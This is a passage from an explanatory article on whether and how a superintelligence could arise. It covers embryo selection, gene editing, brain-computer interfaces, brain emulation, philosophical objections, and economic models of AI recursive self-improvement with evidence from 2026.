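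*What embryo selection can't do (yet)* reports that polygenic screening of embryos has been on sale since 2019 and is used to assess the risk of conditions such as diabetes and schizophrenia. Some companies also make claims about IQ. According to a reader's comment in Aporia Magazine, a calculator on the website of one such company, Herasight, predicts a gain of about seven points for the best of 10 embryos. The gain rises with the square root of the share of variance in IQ that a predictor explains, so more than doubling the 2019 figure for the gain would take a predictor that explained roughly a fifth of the variance, about five times as much as in 2019.

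An independent simulation of 100,000 families, reported in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the gain from 10 embryos at about six IQ points, even with the best predictor the present method could produce. The paper compares this with a difference of about eight points between two tests of the same person. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* had put the ceiling higher, at nine points, because it assumed that common genetic variants could explain at least a third of the variance in IQ.

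| Estimate | Gain from the best of 10 embryos | Predictor | Independent of companies that sell screening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 11.5 points | perfect | yes |
| Karavani and colleagues | about 3 points | the best of 2019 | yes |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 9 points | the best possible from common variants | yes |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | about 6 points | the best possible by the present method | yes |
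| Herasight's calculator | about 7 points | the company's own | no, and the figure is second-hand |

The disagreement matters to parents deciding whether to pay for a test, but it doesn't affect whether selection could produce a superintelligence, because even the highest figure is less than one standard deviation.

### Repeating the selection

Selection could achieve much more if each generation did not have to grow up before producing the next. Iterated embryo selection is a proposal to run many generations in the laboratory. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, Carl Shulman first described it in its current form in 2009. Technicians would pick the highest-scoring embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They would repeat the cycle, and a woman would carry only an embryo from the last round. Shulman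 and Bostrom supposed that the new eggs and sperm could mature within six months.

If every round added 11.5 points, nine rounds would take the average embryo from 100 to just over 200 in less than five years. If IQ scores follow a bell curve, nobody alive should have one that high. With a predictor that explained only a tenth of the genetic variance, the same gain would take about 28 rounds, or 14 years.

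The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* describes laboratory progress mostly in mice and rats, and warns that the whole procedure may not be feasible for decades. The gains would also shrink with each round. Selected embryos become more alike, which leaves less variation to select from, and inbreeding brings harmful recessive variants together. Shulman and Bostrom suggested starting with many donors or using part of the selection to remove harmful variants. Either remedy would tend to make the child less closely related to its parents, which could deter them.

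Human intelligence may be able to rise far above its present range. Suppose that 1,000 genetic variants affected intelligence equally, and that everyone had an even chance of inheriting the better version of each. The average person would have 500 of the better versions, with a standard deviation of about 16. Even among eight billion people, the person with the most would have only about 600. Someone with all 1,000 would be more than 31 standard deviations above the average.

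But nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up so far beyond the range in which researchers have measured them. A man 31 standard deviations above the average height would be over three and a half metres tall, and his heart and joints would probably fail. Chicken breeders have shown that selection can go far beyond the original range, but they have met a milder version of the same problem. A modern meat chicken weighs about four times as much as a 1950s bird of the same age and is prone to leg and heart trouble.

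Bostrom thought genetic technology might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Such a person might not be superintelligent. A commenter on *SRG 4* argued that even someone three standard deviations above John von Neumann could not be an expert in every field at once, because nobody has enough time or memory.

The faster the person learns, the less serious this objection is. If an ordinary scholar needs eight years to reach the forefront of a field, someone who learned ten times faster could master 50 fields in 40 years. This person would surpass the best specialists in any field they studied, but would still be a beginner in the others. They might count as superintelligent if the definition covers what an intellect could learn to do, but not if it covers only what it can do now. Bostrom thought that a well-organised society of such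 people might amount to a collective superintelligence, which would solve the problem by dividing the fields among its members.

### Editing genes

Gene editing changes DNA directly, so it isn't limited to the variants the parents have. Edited children already exist. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV.

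Intelligence is a much harder target, because thousands of variants affect it and each has a very small effect. One of the strongest variants known in 2015 added about half an IQ point. A gain of 100 points would take about 200 edits of that strength, and most variants are weaker. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* reported that, at the time of its estimates, gene editors could make only a few different changes to an embryo, each with some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere.

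Scientists would also have to know which variants to edit. A polygenic score can predict a trait using variants that don't affect it but tend to be inherited with ones that do. Editing those variants would not change the trait. Chemists might one day avoid the risks of editing by building a whole genome with the best-scoring version of every variant, but according to the same analysis, this would cost about a billion dollars and is more than 15 years away.

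The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce has nevertheless suggested that gene editing could lead to superintelligence. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he imagines "biohackers" who rewrite their own genes with the help of narrow AI and get better at it with each improvement. His argument resembles Good's, with people in place of machines.

But the timing would be very different. If people edited embryos, each round would take about 20 years, because the enhanced children would have to grow up before they could design the next one. Pearce's biohackers would avoid this delay by editing themselves. But much of the brain's structure forms before birth and in childhood, and an adult would have to get the new genes into billions of existing neurons.

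### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity for a computer to interpret, and some experimental devices can also stimulate the brain. Electrodes inside the skull give clearer readings than sensors on the scalp, but they require surgery.

Implants have so far been most useful for restoring lost abilities. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), a review of AI and human enhancement, describes studies in which people with paralysis used their thoughts to control tablets, wheelchairs, speech synthesisers and robotic limbs. Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant into a human patient in January 2024. The patient, a man paralysed below the shoulders, used it to move a cursor and play chess on a computer.

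Erler and Müller call some of these devices "therapeutic enhancements", because healthy people cannot control machines by thought alone. The label fairly describes how the patient moves the cursor, but most people can achieve the same results with a mouse, and the implant does not make him better at chess.

The evidence that interfaces improve healthy people's thinking is much weaker. BrainCo, for example, designed a headband that measures electrical activity through the scalp and is supposed to show teachers whether their pupils are paying attention. Some Chinese schools have tried it, but Erler and Müller report doubts about the reliability of such devices. Musk has said that he wants interfaces to lead eventually to "superhuman intelligence", but Erler and Müller write that it is "much less clear" how they would do so.

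Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that brain-computer interfaces were a poor route to superintelligence, partly because of the medical risks. Implants can cause infections and bleeding, and in one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. A patient with a severe disability might accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return.

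Bostrom also thought that healthy people could get most of the benefits without surgery, by using computers outside the body. The retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain is specialised for interpreting them. A faster connection would not help much, because people would still have to understand the information they received. To speed up that understanding, engineers would have to replace nearly all the parts of the brain used for thinking. He pointed out that this would amount to building an AGI, which would work just as well outside the skull.

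The medical part of this argument may weaken as surgery improves and electrodes get smaller. The comparison with the eye also covers only information entering the brain, and information leaves much more slowly. A person typing 60 words a minute conveys perhaps five or six bits per second, so an implant that read intended words directly could save a lot of time. But it would only help people express their thoughts faster, so someone who spends a morning working out one sentence would save a few seconds.

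A more ambitious idea is to use implants to improve the brain's own wiring. *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022) suggests connecting distant brain areas with artificial wires, which take up less space than nerve fibres. The post also gives two reasons this might fail. The bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain contains over 200 million fibres, so surgeons might have to add millions of wires to make a noticeable difference, and each wire could do a little damage. Neurons may also be close to the limit of what they can compute, in which case extra connections would not help.

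Some writers hope instead that people will be able to download knowledge from one brain to another. Bostrom thought this infeasible because brains don't store information in a standard format. Each person stores the concept of a dog, for example, in a pattern of connections that developed from their own experience, and the same pattern would mean nothing in another brain.

### Relying on AI tools

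People can already get help from a machine without surgery. Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements, which alter how a person functions, from tools, which do part of the work for them. A calculator gives someone the right answer to a long multiplication without making them better at mathematics. Erler and Müller use the broader term "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves a person's decisions or mental performance, whether or not it changes the person. Their examples include programs that help doctors diagnose patients and proposed "moral advisers" that would warn users when tiredness was affecting their judgement.

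If a person with a very powerful AI could outperform every human expert, the pair might count as a superintelligence. One commenter on *SRG 4* argued that most of the superintelligence would come from the AI, but another replied that the AI would have serious gaps in its abilities, which the person would fill.

The history of chess suggests that both could be right at different times. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament of the kind Vinge had wanted, in which people and computers could play as a team, against teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which positions their programs should examine and which program to trust. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their play.

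A useful test is to remove the person and see whether the results get worse. If they get much worse, the person contributes something essential and can reasonably be called an augmented human. If they hardly change, the machine is the superintelligence and the person only has access to it. The test is harder to apply to someone who has relied on a machine for so long that they can't think well without it. Some philosophers would say the machine had become part of that person's mind.

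### Whole-brain emulation

An emulation would be a copy of a human mind that runs on a machine. Most people expect the first emulation procedure to destroy the original brain. Technicians would freeze the brain, cut it into very thin layers, and record the neurons and connections in each one. They would then load the data into a computer model that imitates how neurons behave. If the model were accurate enough, it would think as the original person did.

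In *Whole brain emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a roadmap for the technology and described emulation as the ultimate goal of computational neuroscience. They noted that people could keep backup copies of themselves, and that copying brains could profoundly change the economy.

Neuroscientists are still a long way from emulating a human brain. In 2024 they published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, or roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram shows which neurons are connected, but an emulation would also require data on how strongly each connection acts and how it changes as the brain learns.

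An emulation running at normal speed would be no more intelligent than the person it came from, but faster hardware could turn it into a speed superintelligence. Embryo selection offers no such speedup, because a child with better genes still has neurons that work at the usual speed.

Emulations might also be easier to improve than people. Researchers could enlarge the working memory of one copy, see whether it thought better, and go back to the original if it didn't. But if emulations are conscious, deleting a failed copy might amount to killing someone. Researchers might also find the mind very hard to improve, since nobody designed it and it has no documentation.

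Such a being could be classed as an enhanced human or an artificial superintelligence, depending on which features one considers more important. Like a machine, it is fast and can be copied exactly, but it has the memories and values of a particular person.

### Humans and machines compared

Genetic methods are the most plausible way to produce a better human mind, but they are slow. A child from an embryo selected in 2026 would turn 18 in about 2045, and would need several more years to master a field. A machine might also take decades to invent, but once it existed, its owners could run another copy as soon as they had the hardware.

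An apparent advantage of human enhancement over building a machine from scratch is that an enhanced person would probably start with ordinary human attachments and an understanding of what other people care about. People could not assume that a machine would have even ordinary human motives. Human values do not guarantee good behaviour, however, since history's tyrants had them too, and Vinge came to worry about a sinister elite of amplified people.

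| | Enhanced human | Whole-brain emulation | Machine built from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | close to the present human speed | depends on the hardware, and could be far above human speed | depends on the hardware and the program |
| Copying | impossible, since a clone would share only the genes | exact, including memories | exact, including everything it has learned |
| Scale | limited by the size of the skull and the brain's energy supply | could use more hardware, though a human mind might not benefit from all of it | could grow with the hardware as far as its design allows |
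| Starting values | human, shaped by genes and upbringing | those of the person whose brain was scanned | those that its design and training produce |
| Time needed | about 20 years for each generation, after the method works | unknown for the first, short for each copy | unknown for the first, short for each copy |

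## Why think a superior intellect is possible, and why doubt it?

People who say superintelligence is possible may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the laws of nature permit an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. A stronger claim is that people could build such an intellect or become one. The strongest is that this will happen soon. We can call these the possibility, feasibility and timing hypotheses.

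Something can be possible without being feasible. No law of physics forbids a solid gold sphere a kilometre wide, but all the gold ever mined would fit in a cube about 22 metres across, so people could not make one. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) applies this distinction to AI by examining separately how much more capable than humans it could become and how easily it could get there.

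| Hypothesis | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | a single example, made or found anywhere | a proof that no physical system can think much better than people do |
| Feasibility | someone building or becoming a superintelligence | a proof that every route is closed to us, perhaps for lack of energy or time |
| Timing | a superintelligence that exists by the stated date | the date passing without one |

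If a superintelligence arrives soon, that will show it was feasible, and therefore possible, but a failed forecast shows only that the date was wrong. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, and according to Chalmers, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021. Both dates passed without one, but people may still build such a machine.

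For the same reason, a failure to find a superintelligence cannot refute the possibility hypothesis. Nobody has found a gold sphere a kilometre wide, but that does not show that physics rules one out. Repeated failures to build a superintelligence would count against feasibility, but only if the builders had suitable tools. Inventors failed for centuries to fly heavier-than-air machines, partly because they had no engine that was light and powerful enough.

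### What evolution suggests

The case for the possibility hypothesis starts with human beings, whose existence proves that matter can think at the human level. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached or come close to the upper limit of intelligence. Natural selection favours a cleverer brain only while its benefits for reproduction outweigh its drawbacks, which include a greater need for food, slower growth and more difficult births. Those drawbacks could have halted the rise of intelligence well below the highest level that physics allows. Evolution also left animals' running speed well below what is physically possible. A cheetah can run at about 100 kilometres an hour, and a racing car can go three times as fast.

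Comparing humans with chimpanzees suggests how much a better brain might matter. The AI researcher François Chollet complained in a 2017 essay that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners "almost supernatural capabilities to shape their environment". Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. The human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated roughly six or seven million years ago. Yet chimpanzees' survival now depends largely on what people do with their forests.

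This is good evidence that differences between minds can have enormous effects, but weaker evidence that something else could surpass us by a similar margin, because one large step in ability doesn't guarantee another. People also owe much of their power over chimpanzees to knowledge from earlier generations. A person who grew up alone in a forest, without language or tools, might not live much better than the chimpanzees there.

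### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers's 2010 essay gives the most careful argument that people could get from human-level machines (AI) to machines above that level (AI+) and then to superintelligence (AI++).

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
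4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a legal ban. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument supports only a very loose version of the timing hypothesis. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

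The equivalence premise is that people can build a mind as good as their own. Chalmers gives two arguments for it. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

One objection to the appeal to evolution is that evolution may have produced intelligence only through luck. If intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still see that evolution had produced them, so they couldn't infer from their own existence that the process was easy to repeat. Chalmers acknowledges that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, but thinks the argument still has some force.

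Other critics deny that a computer could do what a brain does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an AI does not have to be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses special physical processes, engineers could try to build a device that uses them too. His reply fails only if some nonphysical process helps control the brain and nobody can reproduce it. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the question settled.

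The extension premise is the claim that people can produce intelligence beyond the human level. Whether it holds depends on how they reach the human level, because some methods are easier to improve than others. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers points out that improving sex would not make the children cleverer. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, since a perfect copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Engineers can usually improve programs, learning methods and artificial evolution, however, and Chalmers expects at least one of these methods to work.

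An opponent could reply that humans are at a local maximum, where every small change to a mind makes it worse. Chalmers thinks this unlikely because a mind can vary in so many ways that at least one change would probably help. Designers can also jump to a very different kind of mind, whereas evolution can reach one only through small steps that each work.

The claim that the lead over humans will become large depends on the amplification premise, which is the most disputed of the three. Its main support is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence and each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th machine would pass the threshold.

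If the gains shrink, however, the series might never reach AI++. If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, the next is 5% more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5% more intelligent than that, and so on, each machine will improve on the last, but none will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the humans who began the series.

Prinz (2013) objected that if this reasoning were right, the singularity would already exist. People have been raising their own abilities for thousands of years with writing, schools and computers, each of which helped them invent others, and no intelligence explosion has followed. Chalmers could answer that these tools hardly changed their users' brains. The example still shows that improvements can lead to further improvements for a very long time without causing an explosion.

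Chalmers expected deliberate choices to be the most likely obstacle. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not block AI or AI+ development, because a foreign power might then develop them first. The ban that Sanders and Casar have proposed would be a defeater of this kind.

### Are human minds already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a machine could have a fundamentally better kind of mind than ours. He holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares minds to general-purpose computers, each of which can do whatever another can, given enough time and memory.

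In a passage discussed in the online thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch predicts that AI will arrive in a sudden "jump to universality" from something much less powerful. He thinks a chatbot can keep getting better at imitating people without coming any closer to this jump. A machine that made the jump would, in his view, be a universal explainer like us and could surpass us only in speed and memory.

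A participant in the thread replied that such differences in quantity "amount to qualitative limitations". A truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which people do not have. In 2016, three mathematicians published a computer-generated proof that took up 200 terabytes. A person can follow any single step and so could understand the proof in principle, but reading all of it at an ordinary pace would take about 300,000 years.

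The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged Deutsch's claim about people. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and the interviewer asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. A defender of Deutsch could say that these people lack knowledge or interest rather than capacity. This seems hard to test, because anyone who never learned the theory could always have lacked knowledge or interest.

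If Deutsch is right, a quality superintelligence, Bostrom's term for a mind that thinks in a better way, is impossible. A speed superintelligence would still be possible, and with enough memory it could outperform people in nearly every field, so Deutsch's claim doesn't refute any of the three hypotheses.

### Is intelligence tied to its setting?

Chollet argued in the same 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Crivello's blog post *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces Chollet's summary of the argument. Chollet called intelligence "situational", meaning that a brain works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also argued that most human intelligence is stored in our civilisation rather than in our heads. He concluded that our surroundings, not our brains, now limit us, so a better brain in the same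 surroundings would achieve little more.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems, including with technology. A person born 10,000 years ago probably had about as much intelligence as a person today, but far less techne. Chollet is right that most of the difference between their achievements comes from techne.

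Intelligence still matters, because civilisation raises what a mind can achieve only if the mind can use it. A chimpanzee in a university library has access to the same books as the students but can't learn physics from them. A better mind might make better use of civilisation. A machine could also read books, buy equipment and hire people, so it would not have to rebuild human culture.

Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarized as "you can't outperform brute-force search on random instances of an optimization problem". Aaronson called the result trivial and was "profoundly annoyed" by Chollet's use of it. The theorem averages over every possible problem, including those with no pattern, such as guessing random numbers, where no method can do well. Real problems have patterns, which is why an engineer can design a bridge without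 trying every arrangement of steel. If the theorem ruled out minds better than ours, it would also rule out human minds being better than those of mice.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) called the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover a myth. His main objection was that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He has a point when each mind is better at something different. If one is better at music and the other at algebra, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent.

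But Bostrom's definitions do not require a single scale of intelligence. A machine that did far better than people in nearly every field would meet them, however one combined its results across fields. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also found Kelly's case unconvincing.

Chalmers had already shown how to state his argument without a common scale. It requires one ability, such as programming, that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at making systems that have it. Large enough increases in this ability must also bring increases in another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If both conditions hold and nothing interferes, the two abilities rise together, whether or not either counts as intelligence.

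This version explicitly relies on a connection between abilities, which may not hold. A machine that became extremely good at programming might gain no skill at settling disputes. Chalmers replies that it could still become better at building other machines that settle disputes, but he calls the strength of such links an open question.

Kelly's other claims concern different hypotheses. He expected cost to limit any copy of human thinking in another material, which would make such a copy less feasible but not impossible. He also wrote that the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress. Neither claim conflicts with Bostrom's definitions, which require a large lead over humans rather than an infinite one. A superintelligence could have that lead and still have to wait for the results of experiments.

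### Do computers think?

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese symbols to others. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a computer, which also handles symbols by following rules, would not understand anything either.

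Chalmers disagrees with Searle, but his argument does not depend on who is right, because he stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. A system that produced apparently superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it understood them. Bostrom's definitions also concern performance.

Searle assumes in his thought experiment that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the experiment gives no reason to expect machines to do worse than people at any task. If he is right, a machine could outperform every scientist alive without thinking at all, and some people would refuse to call it an intellect. The dispute matters much more to someone who hopes to survive as a brain emulation, because an emulation that behaved like that person but had no experiences would be a poor substitute for survival.

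### The intelligence explosion as one route

Good's intelligence explosion is one of several possible routes to a superintelligence. Human researchers might also build one by steady work, using machines as ordinary tools, or raise human intelligence by genetic methods. Yudkowsky called self-improvement "only one input" into the question of how abilities grow, and noted that programs had recently become much better at the board game Go without redesigning themselves. Evidence against an explosion is therefore mainly evidence about when a superintelligence might arrive.

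The most extreme version also involves speed. Chalmers credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose that designers double the speed of computers every two years. If the designers are programs running on those computers, their first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four, so computer speed would double infinitely many times within four years.

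Physical limits would stop the process well short of infinity. Any step that took a fixed time would also limit how quickly one doubling could follow another. If every new generation of computers needed a new factory, and each factory took a year to build, there could be at most one doubling a year, however fast the designers thought.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) attacks the assumptions about growth. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes that self-improving machines will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

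He first shows how strong this claim is. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and doubling every two years would still take 20 years to produce the same increase. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In one model from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

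Growth like this may not last. The world's population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected an infinite number of people by 2026. The actual figure is about 8.3 billion, and growth has slowed.

Thorstad thinks that claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt.

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one.
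- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, since Amdahl's law applies to the parts of an algorithm too.
- Machines need energy, materials and factories. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms, which makes them hard to shrink further.
- Better hardware has brought less than proportionate gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

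Thorstad supports the last of these points with a study of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

This evidence depends on the units. Chess players are usually rated on the Elo scale, on which every 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds of winning by about ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in points but exponentially in odds. Chalmers had noted that an argument about growing intelligence can succeed on one scale and fail on another. The figures for chess and Go are therefore weak evidence against an explosion until someone justifies measuring intelligence in rating points.

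Thorstad's criticism of the proportionality thesis is more damaging. Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He said that a relatively small difference in their design ability had led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it cannot show the pattern will continue through many generations of machines. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer, so design ability and intelligence are not the same thing.

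Bostrom's argument has a similar weakness. In his model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. To get hyperbolic growth, he assumes that improvement becomes easier as the system becomes more intelligent. He bases this on the supposition that computers have doubled in ability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites economic research which found that the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the usual rate rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

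The same example suggests a reply to Thorstad. Chips kept improving exponentially for four decades, even though ideas became harder to find, because companies kept adding researchers and money. If machines could do research, better machines might supply the extra effort. This reply depends on whether research effort can grow faster than the problems get harder. Chalmers also thought that even with diminishing returns, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

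Thorstad accepts that his arguments do not show that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. An explosion in his sense must make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, whereas Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence specify no such multiple. Even if Thorstad's objections to rapid growth are correct, people might still build a superintelligence over a century of gradual improvement.

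### When would improvement sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turn the dispute into a question about measurable quantities. Most of the group are economists, and Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, which evaluates AI systems. They ask when AI would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which its abilities grow ever faster without more outside inputs such as human researchers and computer chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for abilities that reach infinity in a finite time.

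Their main feedback loop has three links. More capable AI increases the amount of research. More research produces more efficient algorithms, which need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. These algorithms make AI more capable. For each link, they use an elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

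Replacing every human researcher with a machine would therefore not be enough to cause an explosion, though Good supposed it would. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, the product would stay below 1 and progress would slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. They also estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so adding one point would take a gain of roughly 15%. For each one-point gain to lead to another, it must raise research effort by at least 15%.

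To see whether it does, they compare two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

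At that rate, one extra point would eventually produce another 0.56 points, which would produce another 0.32, and so on. The total, including the first point, would be about 2.3 points, so the loop would amplify an improvement but eventually die out. To reach the 15% threshold, the staff would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

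The threshold is just as uncertain, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms are improving. The table below applies the same formula to four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming that research effort triples every year. Pretraining is the first stage of training a model, usually on a huge collection of text.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per point |
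|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | the whole training process | 13% |
| 10 times | the whole training process | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than the table assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. If research effort had also grown tenfold in a year, the threshold would return to about 15%. The calculation is some evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration was under way in September 2026, but a plausible change to one input would reverse that conclusion.

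The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be about 17% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Evidence for and against an acceleration in 2026

Other evidence suggests that AI has become more useful in AI research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress. The company also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Its 2025 models did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Anthropic sells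 these models, so an independent check would be stronger evidence.

Forecasts differ widely. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system might still not start a self-sustaining acceleration, because each successor might be a smaller improvement than the last.

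The strongest evidence against an acceleration concerns computing power. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. A machine that thought of a thousand promising ideas in a morning would still have to wait for chips to test them on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, on how limits to working in parallel could delay a singularity even after machines take over research. A thousand copies of a researcher can't finish a project a thousand times faster if each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

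Better algorithms may also stop helping without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which ability equals training computing power multiplied by either that power or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of computing power, raising the quality of the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone builds more data centres. More capable AI could help pay for them, but building them takes time, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

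Progress might also accelerate in only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest where a computer can easily check the results, as in programming and much of mathematics. Machines could then keep getting better at making AI programs run efficiently while improving slowly at medicine or negotiation. They might pick up broader skills along the way, for instance by discovering how to learn from far fewer examples. If they did not, the acceleration would produce only narrow superhuman systems, and people would still need another route to superintelligence.

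## Has a superintelligence been observed?

By early December 2026 nobody had produced a confirmed superintelligence, though a single one would prove that such an intellect is possible. An AI system had by then helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had been trying to prove for 167 years, and some business leaders were announcing that superintelligence had arrived or soon would.

### What would count as an observation

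Evidence of superintelligence would have to cover a wide range of tasks, because Bostrom's definitions require superiority in nearly every field. Tests of only mathematics and programming could miss that a system which excels at both is very poor at negotiation. The evidence would also have to show a large margin over the best people, and a test on which experts already score 95% leaves almost no room for one.

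Someone other than the developer should do the testing. AI companies sell their systems and choose which results to publish, and outsiders can't interpret a list of successes without knowing how many attempts failed.

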